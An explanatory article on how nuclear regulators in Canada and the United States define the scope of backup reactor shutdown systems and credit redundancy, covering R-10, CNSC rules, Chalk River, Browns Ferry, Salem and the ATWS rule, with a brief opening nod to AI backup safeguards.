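# Must a backup safety system cover every accident? How regulators set the scope of backups and credit redundancy, in nuclear reactors and AI

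## What does it mean to give a backup safety system credit?

A backup safety system performs a safety task when the equipment meant to perform it has failed. Regulators often require one where a single failure could be catastrophic. Nuclear regulators have written such rules for about half a century. Some rules and proposals for artificial intelligence now also call for a separate means of stopping or limiting a system whose main safeguard fails.

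Whoever requires a backup must decide its scope, which is the set of accidents that the owner must show the backup can handle. They must also decide what credit to give it. In safety analysis, credit means permission to assume that a system works and to count its effect. Scope and credit are easy to confuse. Reactor shutdown is a good case for showing the difference because the task is simple to state.

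### Shutting down a reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus in a reactor core, the split releases heat and more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. At steady power, each fission leads to one more on average. To stop the reaction, equipment adds neutron-absorbing material to the core until each generation of fissions is smaller than the one before, a state called subcritical. A rapid automatic shutdown is called a reactor trip, or scram. A trip system has sensors, logic that compares their readings with set values, and a mechanism that delivers the absorber, commonly a set of rods. The measured quantities that can trigger a trip, such as coolant pressure or neutron power, are called trip parameters.

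How fast a shutdown system must act depends on the reactor. In a letter about the CANDU 3, a Canadian design, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1994) put the time available in the worst loss-of-coolant accident at about two seconds, because losing coolant in that reactor speeds up the chain reaction. The CANDU 3 therefore had two fast shutdown systems. Rods would act first, at a preset level of core power. If power kept rising to a second set point, it would trigger the other system, which uses a liquid neutron absorber. Canada requires such pairs, and according to Bereznai's *Special Safety Systems*, each system must be able to make the reactor subcritical and keep it subcritical on its own.

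### Frequent accidents and rare ones

An accident analysis starts from an initiating event, the fault or outside event that sets a sequence going, such as a burst pipe, a stopped pump or an earthquake. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) document *REGDOC-2.4.1, Deterministic Safety Analysis* sorts these events by expected frequency. Events likely to happen at least once in a hundred years of reactor operation, such as a turbine trip or the accidental withdrawal of a single control rod, are "anticipated operational occurrences". Design basis accidents are rarer, down to once in 100,000 reactor-years. They include a main steam line break, which the designer has to provide for even though nobody expects one during the life of a given plant. Anything rarer is a beyond-design-basis accident.

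The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the basic American design rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, define the first class as conditions expected one or more times during the life of the unit, without giving a number. One listed example is the loss of all offsite power. A newer American rule, *§ 53.020 Definitions* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), uses the term "anticipated event sequence" for much the same idea. The name that matters most for backups is "anticipated transient".

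How much harm regulators tolerate depends on the class of event. For new Canadian plants, the CNSC allows the most exposed groups of the public a dose of up to 0.5 millisievert in the 30 days after an anticipated transient, and up to 20 millisieverts, forty times as much, after a design basis accident.

### What an analyst may assume

The CNSC defines crediting as assuming, in an analysis, that a piece of equipment operates correctly or that an operator acts correctly. The analyst may credit a safety system only if it is fit to work in the heat, pressure or shaking that the accident produces, and must assume the lowest performance that the plant's operating limits permit. Operators normally get no credit for actions in the control room during the first 15 minutes after a clear sign that they need to act, or for actions elsewhere during the first 30 minutes. An analysis of a two-second accident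 therefore gives operators no credit.

The rules are even stricter for ordinary control systems, which keep a plant steady from day to day. In the main analysis of safety systems, the analyst gives them no credit for helping but must include their action if it would make the accident worse. The analyst also assumes a loss of offsite power, unless there is a good reason not to, and calculates radiation doses for the worst weather. Analysis that uses deliberately unfavourable assumptions like these is called conservative, while best-estimate analysis uses realistic ones.

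So credit belongs to the calculation. A system can be sitting in the plant, in perfect working order, and have none.

### Why spare channels do not make a second system

Redundancy means having more equipment than a task needs. For example, a trip system might have three pressure sensors, each feeding its own channel of electronics, and trip the reactor when any two readings pass the set value. If one sensor fails, the other two can still trip the reactor.

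This arrangement is a way to meet the single-failure criterion, the rule that a safety system must still do its job when any one of its components fails. Nie, Stretch and colleagues (2006), in *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to the Advanced CANDU Reactor (ACR)*, trace the rule to the US Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1960s. The commission applied it first to the systems that sense trouble and start protective action, and then to emergency core cooling. To check whether a system meets the rule, an analyst assumes a failure in each element in turn and keeps the worst result for each limit. Nie and colleagues assume that any failure that no alarm or test would reveal has already happened when the accident begins.

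The criterion addresses random failures but does much less about common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components at once. The cause can be a flood, an earthquake, a design error, a manufacturing flaw or a maintenance mistake. For example, if three identical channels run the same faulty software, all three will be wrong together, and adding a fourth identical channel does not help.

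American rules are oddly unfinished on this point. The Code of Federal Regulations counts several failures that result from one occurrence as a single failure, which sounds as if it took in common causes. But its introduction, as it stood in August 2026, still lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters for which suitable design requirements have yet to be defined. (The wording may not last: the NRC has to revise its regulations wholesale under an executive order of May 2025.)

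Engineers have two main defences against common causes of failure. Diversity means performing the same task by different means, such as rods in one system and liquid absorber in the other, so that one flaw is less likely to defeat both. The American criteria require designers to use it in protection systems "to the extent practical". Independence means having no shared parts or influences. Nie and colleagues check for it by looking for shared equipment or points of vulnerability, such as valves, relays, switchgear, power sources and cooling water. In probability theory, independence instead means that the failure of one system leaves the other's chance of failing unchanged, which separate equipment does not guarantee.

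If all three pressure channels work but the rods jam, the plant has no other way to shut down. The channels are redundant only up to the point where their signals meet. Adding a second trip parameter would not help if it fed the same rods. *The Use of Two Shutdown Systems in Reactors* (1977), from Canada's former regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, required two shutdown systems of diverse design that were physically and functionally separate. Redundancy within one system did not count as the second system, but each system also needed enough of it to survive any single failure.

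Nie and colleagues note that a plant can also get redundancy from two or more separate systems that have no spare trains inside them. Two systems may therefore provide the redundancy that a safety task needs, but spare trains within one system do not provide a second system.

### Scope and credit are separate decisions

A full-scope backup must handle every accident for which the plant needs the primary system, while a partial-scope backup must handle only some of them. The American criteria require full-scope backup for electricity. A plant must have an onsite and an offsite supply, and each must have enough capacity for both anticipated occurrences and postulated accidents, assuming the other supply isn't working. For shutdown, the United States chose a partial-scope backup that covers anticipated transients.

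The scope required of a backup doesn't determine how much credit it gets. A regulator could require a backup to cover every accident, then let the owner submit only the results of whichever system does better. The backup's own performance would never appear in the analysis, so the scope requirement would have almost no effect. A regulator could also require a backup only for frequent accidents, but let the owner rely on it completely for those accidents.

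In an invented example, a reactor has two shutdown systems, and analysts have calculated what happens in three accidents when each system works alone. They express each result as a fraction of the permitted limit, so anything above 1.0 fails.

| Accident (invented) | System 1 alone | System 2 alone | Result if the better system gets the credit | Result if the less effective system gets the credit |
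|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The reactor passes A, B and C if the safety case may credit the more effective system. If the safety case may credit only the less effective one, the reactor still passes A and B but fails C.

The less effective system is system 2 in accident A and system 1 in accident B. This can happen because one system acts faster while the other puts its absorber where it is needed in a particular accident, or because the two respond to different trip parameters. For example, a small leak may bring pressure close to a set value without passing it, a condition the CNSC calls blinding. A system that trips on pressure is then slow to act, while one that trips on something else is not. So "assume the primary system has failed" and "credit the less effective system" are different rules. If system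 1 is the primary, the first rule gives 0.5 for accident B and the second gives 0.6.

The stricter rule is justified by what an owner can usually show. An owner may have good evidence that at least one of two diverse systems will work, but that supports claiming only the less effective system's result, because the worse system might be the one that works. To claim 0.8 in accident C, the owner needs the stronger premise that system 1 in particular will work, and then it is hard to say what system 2 contributes in that accident. Against the stricter rule, an owner can fairly object that it applies a limit chosen for accident C to a rarer event, accident C together with the failure of system 1, when rarer events normally have looser limits.

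A third rule would credit both systems acting together. The table doesn't include that result, which needs a separate calculation. Sometimes the pair would do no better than system 1 alone, because with staggered set points like those of the CANDU 3, the rods may shut the reactor down so quickly that the second system never starts. In a fourth invented accident, D, system 1 gives 1.1, system 2 gives 1.2 and the pair gives 0.9, so D passes only with joint credit. But the plant then has no backup in that accident, since losing either system takes it over the limit. In 1977 the Atomic Energy Control Board ruled out joint credit by requiring applicants to show that the combined action of the two systems was not necessary.

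A safety case can also credit a second system with lowering the probability that shutdown fails altogether, but this requires evidence on how often both systems fail together.

### What can a regulator do about accident C?

With the less effective system credited, accident C is at 1.3. The regulator can require a stronger backup, so that the result with system 2 is also below 1.0. The CNSC does this in its guidance for reactors that could suffer severe core damage and an early threat to the containment building if fast shutdown failed during an accident. Such a reactor needs two equally effective fast shutdown systems that both meet the same criteria.

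The regulator can instead keep system 2 as it is and relax the test. For reactors that can withstand a failed fast shutdown without that kind of damage, the CNSC considers the combined frequency of the initiating event and the failure. An anticipated transient with a failed first system may be rare enough to count as a design basis accident, and then the design basis dose limit applies to the backup. Suppose accident C is an anticipated transient. System 2's result of 1.3 times the limit is then a dose of 0.65 millisievert, which exceeds the limit of 0.5 for anticipated transients but is about 3 per cent of the design basis limit of 20. Whether the same hardware passes therefore depends on which limit the regulator applies.

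More realistic analysis can have a similar effect. The CNSC accepts realistic assumptions for beyond-design-basis accidents and does not require the single-failure criterion for them, and a design basis accident combined with a failed shutdown system may fall into that class. Reclassifying the accident changes the calculation without improving the plant, but the conservative figure may be unrealistic too. CNSC guidance warns that an analyst who sets every input independently to its worst value can end up describing a physically impossible plant state. Only a second calculation, with realistic assumptions, can show whether 1.3 reflects a weak backup or pessimistic inputs.

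The remaining choice is not to require the backup to handle accident C, because C is rare. American rules do this for reactor shutdown. They require specific equipment for an "anticipated transient without scram" (ATWS), in which an expected disturbance occurs and the reactor fails to shut down automatically. In boiling water reactors, for example, this equipment must automatically trip the coolant recirculation pumps, according to the eCFR. The requirement doesn't cover a rarer accident combined with a failed shutdown.

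The case for excusing the backup depends heavily on the estimated frequency of C, and an owner with a weak backup has an incentive to want a low estimate. The CNSC guards against this when it classifies events. An event near the border between two classes, or one whose frequency is very uncertain, goes into the more frequent class. Without sufficient justification, an analyst should not split an event into parts so that one of them falls into a rarer class.

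## Why did Canada require two complete shutdown systems, and what does it credit?

On 12 December 1952, operators at Chalk River, Ontario, were running a low-power experiment on NRX, a research reactor, when a series of mistakes and equipment faults caused its power to rise. They tried to shut it down, but several absorber rods failed to drop fully into the core. Some of the cooling water boiled, which in NRX sped up the chain reaction, and fuel melted. The operators stopped the reaction by draining the heavy water around the fuel.

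That heavy water was the reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. Draining it was a different way to shut down the reactor from dropping rods, and it worked when the rods had not, although too late to save the fuel. Canadian engineers had learned from experience that shutdown equipment can fail when they need it. They also came to keep it separate from the equipment that controls day-to-day power.

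The number of shutdown systems a power reactor needs depended largely on the physics of CANDU, the Canadian power reactor, and the accident did not settle it.

### Why losing coolant raises a CANDU reactor's power

A CANDU reactor uses heavy water as both coolant and moderator, and keeps the two separate. The coolant flows at high pressure through tubes that hold the fuel, while the moderator sits at low pressure in a large tank around the tubes. If a pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, the moderator still slows neutrons. Without coolant around the fuel, slightly more of those neutrons cause fission, so power rises just as the fuel loses its cooling.

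Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator, so when they lose it, the chain reaction dies away on its own, at least until emergency water refills the core. The CNSC notes in *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities*, the 2014 edition of its design rules for new plants, that most pressurized water reactors take no credit for rod movement in a large loss-of-coolant accident. A CANDU reactor depends on fast shutdown in the same accident.

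Canada never banned this behaviour. The 2014 edition has no specific requirement on whether a change in the core, such as a rise in temperature or a loss of coolant, speeds up or slows down the chain reaction. Instead, the designer should show that any accident made worse by such an effect is either acceptable or "satisfactorily mitigated by other design features". The main such feature in a CANDU reactor is fast shutdown, so the design depends heavily on it.

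### Absorber rods and liquid poison

CANDU engineers call the two systems shutdown system 1 and shutdown system 2. In shutdown system 1, as Bereznai describes it, electric clutches hold absorber rods out of the core. Cutting the current releases the rods, and gravity and springs drive them down into the moderator. They must take effect within two seconds. A loss of power also releases the rods, so it shuts the reactor down instead of disabling the system.

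Three channels take nine types of measurement, including neutron power, coolant flow and the pressure in the reactor building. Each channel has its own sensors, power supply and trip computer. Any two channels can drop the rods, even if one is responding to low flow and the other to high pressure.

Shutdown system 2 injects a liquid through nozzles into the moderator. The liquid contains gadolinium, which engineers call a poison because it strongly absorbs neutrons. The two systems have separate instruments. For example, half of the coolant-flow measuring points serve the rods, and the other half serve the liquid system.

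Analysts credit each system with less than its full strength. When they assess the rods, they leave out the liquid system and assume that the two most effective rods are missing. The CNSC gives an example of why an analyst might remove two rods. One could be out of service for testing when the accident starts, and the single-failure criterion requires the analyst to assume that another fails on demand. Because this analysis allows for only one rod being out for testing, the operator may not test another until that one is back in service.

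If a fuel channel bursts inside the core, analysts also give no credit to any rods that the burst would damage. The remaining rods must shut the reactor down and keep it shut down until the analysis can credit operator action. To assess the liquid system, analysts leave out all the rods and the most effective nozzle. In each case, the remaining equipment must reduce power quickly and far enough that the available cooling is sufficient.

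These penalties add to the assumed loss of the other system, so a result for "the rods alone" is for an impaired set of rods. Both systems usually have some margin that is not credited in the safety case.

### The dose test of 1977

In January 1977 the Atomic Energy Control Board set out the requirement for two shutdown systems in a policy statement, R-10. The policy applied to every power reactor licensed for construction in Canada after 1 January 1977, unless the Board approved otherwise. Part I gives the licensing requirements, and Part II explains how to apply them.

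In Part I, the Board required each shutdown system to be at least as good in design, construction, testing and upkeep as the one it expected in older plants, so neither could be a lower-quality spare. Each also had to be separate from the other, the plant's ordinary process equipment, the emergency core cooling system and the containment.

The Board defined the scope by consequence. Both systems had to deal with "serious process failures", meaning any failure of ordinary equipment or procedure that could cause a significant release of radioactive material if no safety system acted. The definition does not mention frequency, so an owner could not exempt a system from handling an accident merely by arguing that the accident was rare. But a footnote defers to other documents on which failures the designer must consider.

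Clause 4 turns the ban on joint credit into a test, which the applicant had to meet by analysis adequately supported by experiments. The Board divided the test into three conditions, which depend on whether emergency cooling and containment work. The first three columns of this table give the Board's conditions, and the last two give invented results for one pipe break.

| Emergency cooling and containment | Dose limit, whole body | Which system must meet it alone | Rods alone (invented) | Liquid alone (invented) |
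|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.5 rem | At least one | 0.3 rem | 2 rem |
| Cooling unavailable, containment works | 25 rem | Each | 8 rem | 15 rem |
| Cooling works, containment impaired | 25 rem | Each | 12 rem | 20 rem |

A rem is an older unit of radiation dose, equal to 10 millisieverts, so the limits are 5 and 250 millisieverts. They apply to the most exposed individual. The Board also limited the total dose to the surrounding population to 10,000 man-rem in the first condition and 1 million in the other two. The total in man-rem is the sum of each person's dose in rem.

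The invented reactor passes. In the top row, where everything else works, the applicant may submit the result for the more effective shutdown system. That is the rods' 0.3 rem, and the liquid system's 2 rem doesn't count against the plant. In the other two rows, where cooling or containment has failed, both systems have to pass, so the outcome depends on the higher figure in each row, which comes from the less effective system.

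The rule "credit the less effective system" follows from the word "each" in R-10, although the Board did not write the rule there. If each system must pass alone, then in every accident the worse of the two results must be below the limit, whichever system produces it.

The Board was adapting an earlier method, in which Canadian regulators distinguished between a "single failure", where process equipment failed but every safety system worked, and a "dual failure", where one safety system failed too. (This differs from the single-failure criterion, which concerns components inside a system.) Regulators set a looser limit for dual failures because they were rarer. In R-10 the Board called single and dual failures Class 1 and Class 2 failures.

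By that logic, a pipe break in which only the less effective shutdown system works is already a dual failure, so a limit of 25 rem would make sense. The Board didn't write that limit into the top row, but the second row roughly implies it. If the liquid system keeps the dose below 25 rem without emergency cooling, the dose should be no higher when emergency cooling works.

The lower rows are stricter than the old method would suggest. In each, the analyst assumes a process failure, the loss of one shutdown system, and the loss of emergency cooling or part of the containment. The dose from these three failures must still meet the limit for two. So the Board was fairly lenient with the less effective shutdown system when the rest of the plant worked, but strict when emergency cooling or part of the containment had also failed.

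Clause 4(i) requires "at least one" of the systems to be able to limit the consequences of "all serious process failures", which can be read in two ways. On one reading, the applicant can choose the better system for each accident. On the other, a single system must meet the 0.5 rem limit in every accident. Suppose that only the rods met the limit in the pipe break, and that in some other accident the dose was 0.7 rem with the rods and 0.2 rem with the liquid. The reactor would pass on the first reading, using the rods for the pipe break and the liquid for the other accident. It would fail on the second, because neither system meets the limit in both accidents.

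The definition of a Class 1 failure in Part II, clause 2.2, is more problematic. It covers a serious process failure in which either the rods or the liquid system works as designed, with cooling and containment working in both cases. Taken literally, the definition makes the pipe break with only the liquid system working a Class 1 failure, for which the limit is 0.5 rem. The dose in that case is 2 rem. On this reading, both systems must meet the stricter limit, so the words "at least one" in clause 4(i) have no effect.

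The "or" in the definition may mean that the applicant can pick either case. That reading fits Part I, which states the licensing test explicitly, and is probably the better one. But it leaves a fiftyfold gap between the Board's requirements for the more effective system and for the less effective one, and the definition can be read as closing that gap.

### What each system had to do alone

In addition to the dose test, the Atomic Energy Control Board gave each shutdown system, acting alone, three physical tasks (Part II, clauses 3.1 to 3.3).

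Each shutdown system had to prevent the cooling circuit from failing because of excess pressure, overheated fuel or fuel that broke up. The analyst could count on devices such as pressure relief valves only if their design was comparable in quality to that of the main safety systems. Each shutdown system also had to limit the rate and total amount of energy the core produced, so as not to threaten the containment. Finally, each had to keep the reactor subcritical indefinitely, or at least long enough for operators to supplement the system reliably.

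These clauses use "each" throughout, so the less effective system always determines the result. They narrow the gap that clause 4(i) leaves. If the liquid system alone can keep the cooling circuit intact, little radioactive material escapes, and the dose is unlikely to be far higher than if the rods had shut the reactor down. The protection is weaker in a large pipe break, the accident in which the speed of shutdown matters most, because the circuit has failed before either system acts.

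Although the two systems could not be credited jointly, both may well fire in a real accident. Clause 3.9 therefore required a design in which partial or incomplete operation of one would not make the other ineffective. Clause 3.10 gave ordinary process systems no credit for helping either shutdown system, and the CNSC now treats control systems the same way.

A shutdown system needs something to trigger it. Where practicable, the Board wanted each system to have two diverse trip parameters for each serious process failure, making four across the two systems. Manual shutdown by an operator could count as one of them if the operator had enough information and time.

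Bereznai's table lists 18 process failures and the trips that cover them, and it applies to each shutdown system independently. In a large loss of coolant, the main trip responds to a fast rise in neutron power, and the alternatives are high neutron power or high pressure in the reactor building. If the plant loses its normal electricity supply, low coolant flow triggers the main trip, and high coolant pressure is the alternative. If moderator cooling is lost, a high moderator level triggers the main trip, and operators trip the reactor manually as the alternative.

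Some of the alternatives cover only part of an accident's range, such as certain sizes of break. The low-flow and low-pressure trips also switch off automatically when power falls below 0.3 per cent, because they would otherwise interfere during shutdown. So a system with two trips for a type of accident may not have two for every version of it.

The Board also set a target for how long each system could be out of action. Each had to be testable often enough to show, as far as practicable, that its unavailability was below 0.001 years per year, or less than nine hours a year. According to Hessel, in *Reliability of Systems Important to Safety in a Nuclear Facility*, Canada had wanted from the beginning to keep the risk from a nuclear plant below that of other hazardous industries. Nobody could demonstrate that for a whole plant with the techniques of the time, which is partly why the Board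 gradually introduced unavailability limits for shutdown, emergency cooling and containment.

Testing matters because a shutdown system is idle nearly all the time, and a hidden fault remains until a test finds it. On average, the fault has then existed for about half the time between tests. If such faults arise at a rate of *f* per year and tests are *T* years apart, the average unavailability is about *fT*/2. For example, a hypothetical system that develops a disabling fault once in 50 years has an *f* of 0.02. If it is tested every month, its unavailability is about 0.0008, which meets the target. If the same system is tested every three months, its unavailability is 0.0025, which does not.

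However, the reactor may not run at power if either shutdown system is known to be unavailable, according to Bereznai. The second system is credited for covering a failure that nobody has discovered yet.

### Why nobody had to analyse a total failure to shut down

R-10 also makes a concession to plants with two shutdown systems, and this may be worth more to an owner than anything in the dose table. In the preamble to Part II, the Atomic Energy Control Board treated it as credible that any one of the main safety systems might fail when needed in a serious process failure. That principle, applied strictly to a plant with one shutdown system, would require an analysis of a pipe break with no shutdown. But if a plant had two independent systems "of suitable design", the Board accepted that at least one would operate as designed.

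The safety case therefore need not include an accident in which both shutdown systems fail. In every class of failure in R-10, one of them works. Most of the credit for the second system comes from outside the dose calculations, because having it lets the analysis leave out an accident that a CANDU reactor might not survive.

There is a reasonable case for this. Two systems with different absorbers, separate sensors and separate logic should very rarely fail together if each is unavailable for less than nine hours a year. Analysing what would happen if they did is hard, because the core would be breaking up while its power was still rising. An owner may improve safety more by maintaining both systems than by analysing an accident in which both fail.

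The objection is that the Board assumed what most needed proof, that requiring the two systems to be diverse and separate was enough to prevent them from failing together. Both systems act inside the same tank, so an accident that requires a shutdown could also damage both. The CNSC notes that when a fuel channel bursts there, the force of the escaping coolant can damage the guides for the shutoff rods and possibly the nozzles for the liquid.

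The two shutdown systems could also fail together because of their electronics. In the plant that Bereznai describes, both use trip computers, so a mistake in a shared specification or shared software could defeat both the rods and the liquid. The CNSC now advises designers to consider diverse methods for the sensors, logic and actuation of the shutdown means, as well as for the absorber.

Leaving the accident out of the analysis is a problem even if the joint failure is as rare as the Board supposed, because nobody can say how rare the failure needs to be without an estimate of the consequences.

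The CNSC, which replaced the Board in 2000, no longer lets analysts set aside total shutdown failure. An owner now has to show with evidence that it is improbable enough. The CNSC advises that all accident sequences with a failed shutdown should together cause a large release less than once in ten million reactor-years, a tenth of the frequency it allows for large releases from all causes. It also sets a target of fewer than one failure in 100,000 demands for the shutdown function as a whole, and recognizes that the two means of shutdown "may not be completely independent".

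### How "each" became "at least one"

The Atomic Energy Control Board returned to CANDU safety systems in 1991 with three documents for reactors licensed for construction after 1 January 1981. They include *Requirements for Containment Systems for CANDU Nuclear Power Plants* (1991) and R-8, which covers shutdown systems. R-8 lists specific failures, which R-10 left to other documents. It names 13 types, including loss of reactor control, a blocked fuel channel and a stopped coolant pump. A fourteenth entry covers the failure of any other equipment that would damage fuel in the reactor if shutdown did not occur, and a separate table adds the failure of any pipe or header in a fuel cooling system. These two catch-all entries extend the scope of each shutdown system to nearly everything that could require a shutdown.

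The requirements that Bereznai lists, under a title matching R-8's, are also stricter than those of 1977. Each shutdown system, acting alone, must keep doses within the reference limits, and the analyst may credit emergency cooling and containment "as appropriate". The list has no condition that only one of the systems has to meet. If the limit with everything else working is still 0.5 rem, the hypothetical liquid system would now fail because it allows a dose of 2 rem. Each system must also prevent damage to fuel that was sound before the event, except fuel inside a ruptured channel.

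Industry standards took the same approach. A 1980 standard from the CSA Group, a Canadian standards organization, applied equally to each shutdown system in plants that had two. The 2013 edition, *CSA N290.1:13 (R2023)*, incorporated the relevant requirements of both R-8 and R-10.

However, the CNSC has changed the basic rule for new plants. The new rule appeared in section 8.4 of the 2014 design document and is now, in nearly the same words, in section 6.4 of the CNSC's *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2*. A new water-cooled reactor must have two separate, independent and diverse means of shutdown. At least one must be able, on its own, to make the reactor subcritical quickly in anticipated transients and design basis accidents, even with a single failure. At least one must be able, on its own, to make the reactor subcritical and keep it subcritical with high reliability,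 in the most reactive condition the core can reach.

The same means of shutdown could satisfy both requirements, or the designer could split them between two. Rods might act quickly, for example, while a slower liquid system keeps the reactor shut down for days. Either way, the plant still has two means of shutdown, but the CNSC no longer requires each to do the whole job in every case.

Whether a plant needs a second fast means of shutdown depends on the reactor. The CNSC requires one if the credited means could fail during any anticipated transient or design basis accident and the core's own physics could not then keep the reactor within its limits. To apply the rule, a designer calculates what would happen in each of these events without the fast shutdown system. If the plant would fail to meet the acceptance criteria in any of them, it needs a second fast means.

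A CANDU reactor fails this test for a large loss of coolant, because its power rises when coolant escapes. A light-water design, such as the BWRX-300 boiling water reactor, might pass it. So the rule that began with CANDU reactors now applies to a physical property, and a reactor without that property can operate with less equipment.

The wording doesn't specify how much the second fast system must do. If an analysis found that a reactor needed it in only one accident, the designer might propose a system that handles only that accident. For the most vulnerable reactors, the CNSC's advice that the two fast systems be equally effective rules this out. Whether the plant passes then depends on the less effective system, so for CANDU reactors the advice has much the same effect as the Board's use of "each".

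For other reactors, the list of accidents matters more than it did in 1977, because the test covers only anticipated transients and design basis accidents. The Board defined its accidents by what they could release, while the CNSC defines its classes mainly by frequency. But the CNSC may ask an owner to treat a rarer event as a design basis accident, partly based on past practice. Designers can also size a safety system for an accident expected less than once in 100,000 reactor-years, in which case the design basis dose limit still applies.

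The CNSC says the design document largely adopts principles from SSR-2/1, the International Atomic Energy Agency's design standard, and adapts them to Canadian requirements. SSR-2/1 likewise calls for at least two diverse and independent shutdown systems, one of which must be able to keep the reactor subcritical by itself. The Canadian text adds the condition about a second fast means of shutdown.

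The trip rules have also become more flexible. For each means of shutdown that the safety case credits, the CNSC requires one direct trip parameter for every anticipated transient and design basis accident, or two diverse parameters if no direct one exists. The designer must justify calling a parameter direct. Direct parameters measure the challenge to a safety limit, while indirect ones measure only the event behind it. The CNSC prefers direct trips because they are robust and depend little on computer models. An indirect trip might miss an accident if an ordinary control system masks the symptom.

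In 1977 the aim was for each shutdown system to have two trips. A plant could meet the present wording with only two trips in total, one direct trip in each system, if the two were diverse. But the CNSC sets further minimum expectations in its rules for safety analysis.

In other respects trip coverage is stricter now. It must have no gaps within the plant's permitted operating conditions, and the designer has to allow for ageing and record the coverage for the whole range of failures. The additional trips need not all be equally effective. The safety case for a reactor with two means of shutdown may also credit both in one accident and only one in another.

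The new, conditional rule governs applications for new reactors. It applies to plants first licensed before 2014 only if the regulator has written it into their licensing basis. A CANDU reactor from the 1980s can therefore still operate under requirements that grew out of R-10, while a new reactor on the same site must meet the new rule.

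## Why did the United States require a backup only for anticipated transients?

American reactors also need two ways of controlling the chain reaction, but the second is allowed to be slow. Criterion 26 of the General Design Criteria (Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations) requires two independent systems that work on different principles. One uses control rods and must keep the fuel within its limits in normal operation and anticipated transients, with some margin in case rods stick. The other only has to keep up with planned changes in power, including the effect of burning away xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons.

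In a pressurized water reactor, the second system is usually boron dissolved in the cooling water, whose concentration operators adjust gradually. One of the two systems must also be able to hold the reactor subcritical when it is cold, and boron can do that. Criterion 26 does not require the second system to stop the reactor quickly.

For rarer accidents, Criterion 27 lets the owner count the combined effect of the rods, the second system and any neutron absorber that the emergency cooling system injects. Together they must keep the core coolable, again allowing for stuck rods. Canada's 1977 rule required each shutdown system to be sufficient alone. The invented accident D, which exceeds the limit with either system alone but stays below it with both, would fail under the Canadian rule and could pass under an American one.

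Joint credit is easier to defend in a light-water reactor, where a large loss of coolant stops the chain reaction without the rods. Boron in the emergency water then helps keep it stopped when the core refills, so a second fast trip would add little. But other rare accidents need the rods, such as a broken steam line, which cools the water in the core and speeds up the chain reaction.

The rods could still fail to go in at all. Criterion 29 requires an "extremely high probability" that the protection and control systems will work in anticipated transients, but gives no figure.

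### A common disturbance and a failed trip

Typical anticipated transients are a loss of the water supply to the steam generators and a loss of vacuum in the condenser. Robert Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, submitted a staff paper on them in July 1983. The paper, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983), put the average at ten transients a year. An NRC task force, whose report forms part of the paper, counted about four a year that would be serious if the trip failed, and assumed that the trip system fails three times in 100,000 demands.

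For a boiling water reactor, the task force used 4.3 such transients a year. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.3 failures to trip in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the country could expect roughly one such failure a century across its 72 licensed reactors.

The same multiplication is the best argument for leaving rare accidents out. If a pipe break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years and the trip fails as often as before, the combination happens three times in 100 million reactor-years, about 4,000 times less often than an anticipated transient with a failed trip. A backup that also covered the pipe break would remove very little extra risk. The argument fails if the accident disables the trip system, because the two frequencies can no longer be multiplied.

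Regulators had known about the problem since the 1960s. Hanauer (1979), in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram: Will It Ever End?*, wrote that the NRC and its predecessor had been discussing it for at least ten years and that a resolution had seemed assured several times. According to a later NRC staff review, *Anticipated transients without scram for light water reactors*, industry had attacked the staff's 1975 reports as too conservative. Trip systems began to fail after the 1970s, which Lochbaum (2018) describes as a decade of study and counter-study in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a critical history for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

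On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, tripped the reactor by hand during a routine shutdown. Seventy-six of its 185 control rods did not go fully in. Water pressure drives the rods upward in this design, and the water they displace has to drain into empty piping called the scram discharge volume, but part of that piping already held water. The operators had to drain it, and it took several attempts over about 15 minutes to get every rod in.

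The failure at Salem 1, a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor in New Jersey, was electrical. On 25 February 1983 the automatic system failed to trip the reactor when needed. Operators shut it down by hand after 30 seconds, without core damage or a release of radioactive material. The fault was in the circuit breakers that cut power to the electromagnets holding up the control rods. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage relay and a shunt coil, but the automatic signal reached only the relay, while the manual switch worked both. A similar failure had occurred three days earlier.

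NRC investigators found that Salem's owner had paid too little attention to the reliability of the trip system. The events also cast doubt on the staff's estimate of three failures in 100,000 demands. Minogue's paper puts the figure for Westinghouse plants as they were then at up to 20 in 100,000, based on one failure in 250 reactor-years. The staff expected to bring it back down by connecting the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well.

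Both were common-cause failures of redundant equipment. At Browns Ferry, one body of water kept dozens of control rods from inserting fully, and at Salem the same kind of relay failed in both breakers.

### The equipment on the list

In 1981, the NRC's staff proposed a rule based on a performance test, in which each owner would analyse its own plant to show that, after a failed trip, pressure would stay within a set limit, the fuel would remain intact and the containment would hold. Most commenters thought this too open-ended and potentially very expensive. The rule that the Commission issued in June 1984 instead prescribed equipment for each type of reactor, as a group of 22 utilities had suggested. The NRC's *Reduction of Risk from Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) Events* (1984) explains this choice item by item.

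An owner therefore complies by installing the listed equipment and sending the NRC enough information to show it is adequate. The current text, the NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, has the same structure.

Every pressurized water reactor must have equipment, separate from the trip system, that automatically stops the turbine and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps when conditions indicate a failed trip. Power then falls without any absorber being added to the core, because water slows neutrons less well as it gets hotter. Stopping the turbine saves water in the steam generators, and the auxiliary pumps supply more, so the generators can keep removing heat. The task force expected power to settle at about 8 per cent of normal. Injected boron then finishes the shutdown.

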